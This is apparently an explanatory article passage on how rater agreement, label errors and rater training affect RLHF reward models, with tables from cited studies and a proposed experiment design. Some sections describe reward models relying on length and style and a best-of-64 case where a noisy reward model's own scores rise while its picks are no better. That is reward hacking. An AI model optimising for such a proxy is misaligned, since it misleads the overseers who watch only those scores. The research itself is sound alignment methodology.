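The formula also implies that two outputs should get similar scores if raters are split over them, but real reward models don't always behave this way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they gave similar score differences whether raters agreed or disagreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote. A company therefore can't assume that its reward model will give similar scores to outputs its raters disagreed about.

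### When agreement rises and labels get worse

Agreement also rises when raters adopt the same wrong rule. The table compares the effects on the labels and the reward model when all raters choose by length and when all choose by accuracy, for comparisons where the longer summary is less accurate.

| Raters who follow length | Two raters agree | Single labels wrong | Majority of five wrong | Score difference for the accurate summary |
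|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, before training | 52% | 60% | 68% | −0.41 |
| 90%, after bad training | 82% | 90% | 99% | −2.20 |
| 10%, after good training | 82% | 10% | 1% | 2.20 |

Agreement rises from 52% to 82% in both cases, so a company that tracked only agreement would consider the two courses equally successful.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge responses about images, shows how projects use agreement between annotators. After its developers improved the instructions, the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. If the annotators made their mistakes independently, this would correspond to a rise in their accuracy from about 85% to 91%. But the developers used human judgment because these responses had no known right answers to check accuracy against. A shared misreading of the new instructions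 could also have raised agreement.

The same problem affects tests of the reward model. Suppose the company tests it on new labels from the same raters, 60% of whom pick the longer summary. On comparisons where the longer summary is worse, a reward model that always picks the longer one matches 60% of the labels, while one that always picks the accurate one matches only 40%. The test would favour the model that is wrong every time on these comparisons, so the test set needs gold comparisons.

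### Why an average can hide failed transfer

The company can also miss a gain that doesn't transfer if it calculates a single accuracy figure for a mixed dataset. Suppose 70% of the comparisons are of the type raters learned, such as summaries judged for accuracy, and 30% are of a new type, such as medical answers. Untrained raters are right 60% of the time on both.

| Outcome of training | Taught type | New type | Whole dataset |
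|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The gain transfers fully | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| The gain doesn't transfer | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Training harms the new type | 86% | 46% | 74% |

Label accuracy across the whole dataset in the last row is 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 46 = 74, the same as with full transfer. But if raters were split in the same proportion on every comparison of a given type, full transfer would lead the reward model to score the better output 1.05 higher than the worse one on both types. In the last row, the better output would score 1.82 higher on the taught type but 0.16 lower on the new one. The reward model would then lead the language model towards worse medical answers, even though overall label accuracy had risen by 14 points.

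A real reward model learns from summaries and medical answers together, so what it learns from summaries could correct some of the errors on medical answers. It could also learn to rely on a surface feature in one type and then rely on it in the other. The company needs to score the raters' labels, and then the reward model, separately on each type.

A reward model's average accuracy can hide poor performance on hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses separately from their content. One earlier reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, averaged 67.6%. It was right on 88.9% of the easy comparisons but only 42.1% of the hard ones, where the worse response has the more attractive style and guessing would score 50%. We can't tell from these results whether raters were responsible for the preference for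 style, because such models are trained on a mix of human and machine labels.

### Agreement and accuracy in an older study

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Sian Gooding and Hassan Mansoor at Google Research tested how raters' agreement on the training comparisons affects a reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from existing comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained one reward model on each set. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the full dataset's range of agreement, and one was a random sample.

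On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the reward model trained on the set with a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from seeing both easy and difficult examples.

They also checked the reward models' scores against experts' ratings of summaries of news articles. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rank the summaries identically, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

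| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model that did best on the held-out comparisons was among the weaker ones at factual consistency (whether a summary matches its source). A company that wanted accurate summaries would have done better with the high-agreement set or the random one. Only one model was trained on each set, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

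The study supports collecting comparisons that most raters can settle, but it provides little evidence about training raters. Gooding and Mansoor selected comparisons on which people already agreed, often because one summary was obviously better. Teaching people to agree on difficult comparisons could affect the reward model differently.

### Adding errors on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic before training reward models on it. The dataset has 160,800 training comparisons of responses meant to be helpful and harmless. Wu trained several copies of two starting models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

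Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between the chosen and the rejected response shrank much faster. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for Gemma, when about 33% were. This fits the formula, in which random errors shrink the score differences well before they change which response scores higher.

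It also means a real gain from rater training may be hard to see in the reward model's accuracy. If training removed random errors from 10% of the labels, a company might see accuracy improve by only about 1 point.

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. The table shows how often DeBERTa's preference on test comparisons flipped.

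| Labels swapped | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, largest score differences | 23% |
| 30%, smallest score differences | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on close comparisons did nearly as much damage as making half of all the labels wrong. Wu argues that close comparisons contribute more to what the reward model learns. The result is somewhat surprising and needs replication, because swapping the labels on the clearest pairs did far less harm even though it also teaches the model a consistent mistake.

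If it holds up, training that helps raters with difficult comparisons could improve the reward model more than the average gain suggests, because raters probably make most of their mistakes on those comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to produce more disagreement.

Random errors also had an effect that the formula doesn't predict. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, although random swaps don't favour long responses. A likely reason is that length is easy to learn, so the reward model relies on it more when the labels contain less information about anything else. Liu, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that reward models trained on a mix of comparisons with contradictory preferences tended to learn features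 such as text format, an effect they describe as under-studied. Careless raters could therefore strengthen a reward model's bias towards length even if they don't favour long responses themselves.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The picks of the reward model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random ones. But that model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a company that watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

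All of these results are based on treating the dataset's original labels as correct. In another part of the study, 50 people judged comparisons from the same dataset and agreed with its labels only 56% of the time. The experiment shows the effect of adding errors to such data, but not how accurate the original labels were.

### The same people with better guidelines and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to judging improvements in human labelling by the resulting reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators label three separate sets of comparisons, each under a different protocol. The sets had similar mixes of tasks, objectivity and controversy.

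For one set, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. For another, they also saw a description of the comparison, including the qualities a good response should have and a guideline for judging it, which language models had drafted. For the remaining set, they followed the full protocol, which also let them use search engines and language models. They had to search the web to check factual claims and run the code in programming answers, but they made the final judgment themselves.

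The researchers added each set to the data for a starting reward model and measured the average score on tests for reward models.

| Labels added | Average score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is within that margin, and the increase from 0.4 to 1.1 barely exceeds it. The full protocol's lead of 2.8 points over the plain labels is much larger, so the way people label can affect the reward model.

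However, this experiment changed the annotators' guidelines and tools, not their training. The guideline was in front of them for every comparison, so they didn't need to remember a criterion or recognise when it applied. Some of the benefit of the full protocol may have come from the language models' knowledge. If the annotators worked through the protocols in the order the table lists them, practice could also have contributed to the result.

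Other results in the paper also suggest that better labels help more than extra labels. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the starting model. In a smaller test, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3.

People working without language models agreed with the final human-verified labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. The full protocol may therefore have changed about a fifth of the labels, alongside a gain of about 3 points in the reward model. This estimate is loose because people also change some answers when they repeat a task.

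### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model for text on labels from taught raters and another on labels from untaught raters, and tested both on types of comparison that neither group had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this for vehicles on a grid, and Markiewicz and colleagues compared models trained on earlier and later labels, but neither study tested reward models for text.

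A medical study suggests that better labels can improve the model trained on them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained two identical copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, one with rewards based on a benchmark's original labels and the other on corrected labels. On 50 test cases labelled by physicians, the copy trained with the original labels averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained with the corrected labels averaged 51.9%. The test was small, and the task had definite answers and involved no preference raters, but only the labels differed between the two copies.

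For preference raters, the experiment could have five steps.

1. The company randomly assigns raters to training with worked examples or to the same amount of practice without answers.
2. Both groups label the same comparisons, which include the taught type and a new type.
3. The company trains identical reward models on the two sets of labels, with the same number of labels in each.
4. It tests the reward models on gold comparisons of the taught type, the new type, and a further type that appeared in neither set of labels. In half of each test, the longer output is the worse one.
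5. Several weeks later, without new teaching, both groups label fresh comparisons, and the company trains and tests new reward models on those labels.

The further type in step 4 separates transfer by the raters from transfer by the reward model. Raters might fail to apply what they learned about summaries to medical answers, while a reward model trained on their good summary labels might still score medical answers well. The reverse is also possible. To find out which has happened, the company should also train a version of each reward model on labels for the taught type alone.

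The company could divide each group of raters into eight teams and train a separate reward model on each team's labels. With only one reward model per group, a few unusual raters or an unlucky training run could produce the difference between the two models. If accuracy varies between teams with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 points between the groups.

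The tests also need to be large. Suppose that on 15% of the gold comparisons, one reward model is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between them, a study would need about 2,900 gold comparisons for each type. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nearly 12,000. Experts would have to settle the answers to all of them, which may be one reason nobody has published such a study.

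The company could add an inexpensive test of whether training removes random errors or shared ones. It would flip some of the taught raters' labels at random until they are only as accurate as the untaught raters' labels, then train another reward model on the result. If that model still does better than the one trained on the untaught raters' labels, the untaught raters' mistakes are more harmful than random ones, and buying more of their labels would be a poor substitute for training.
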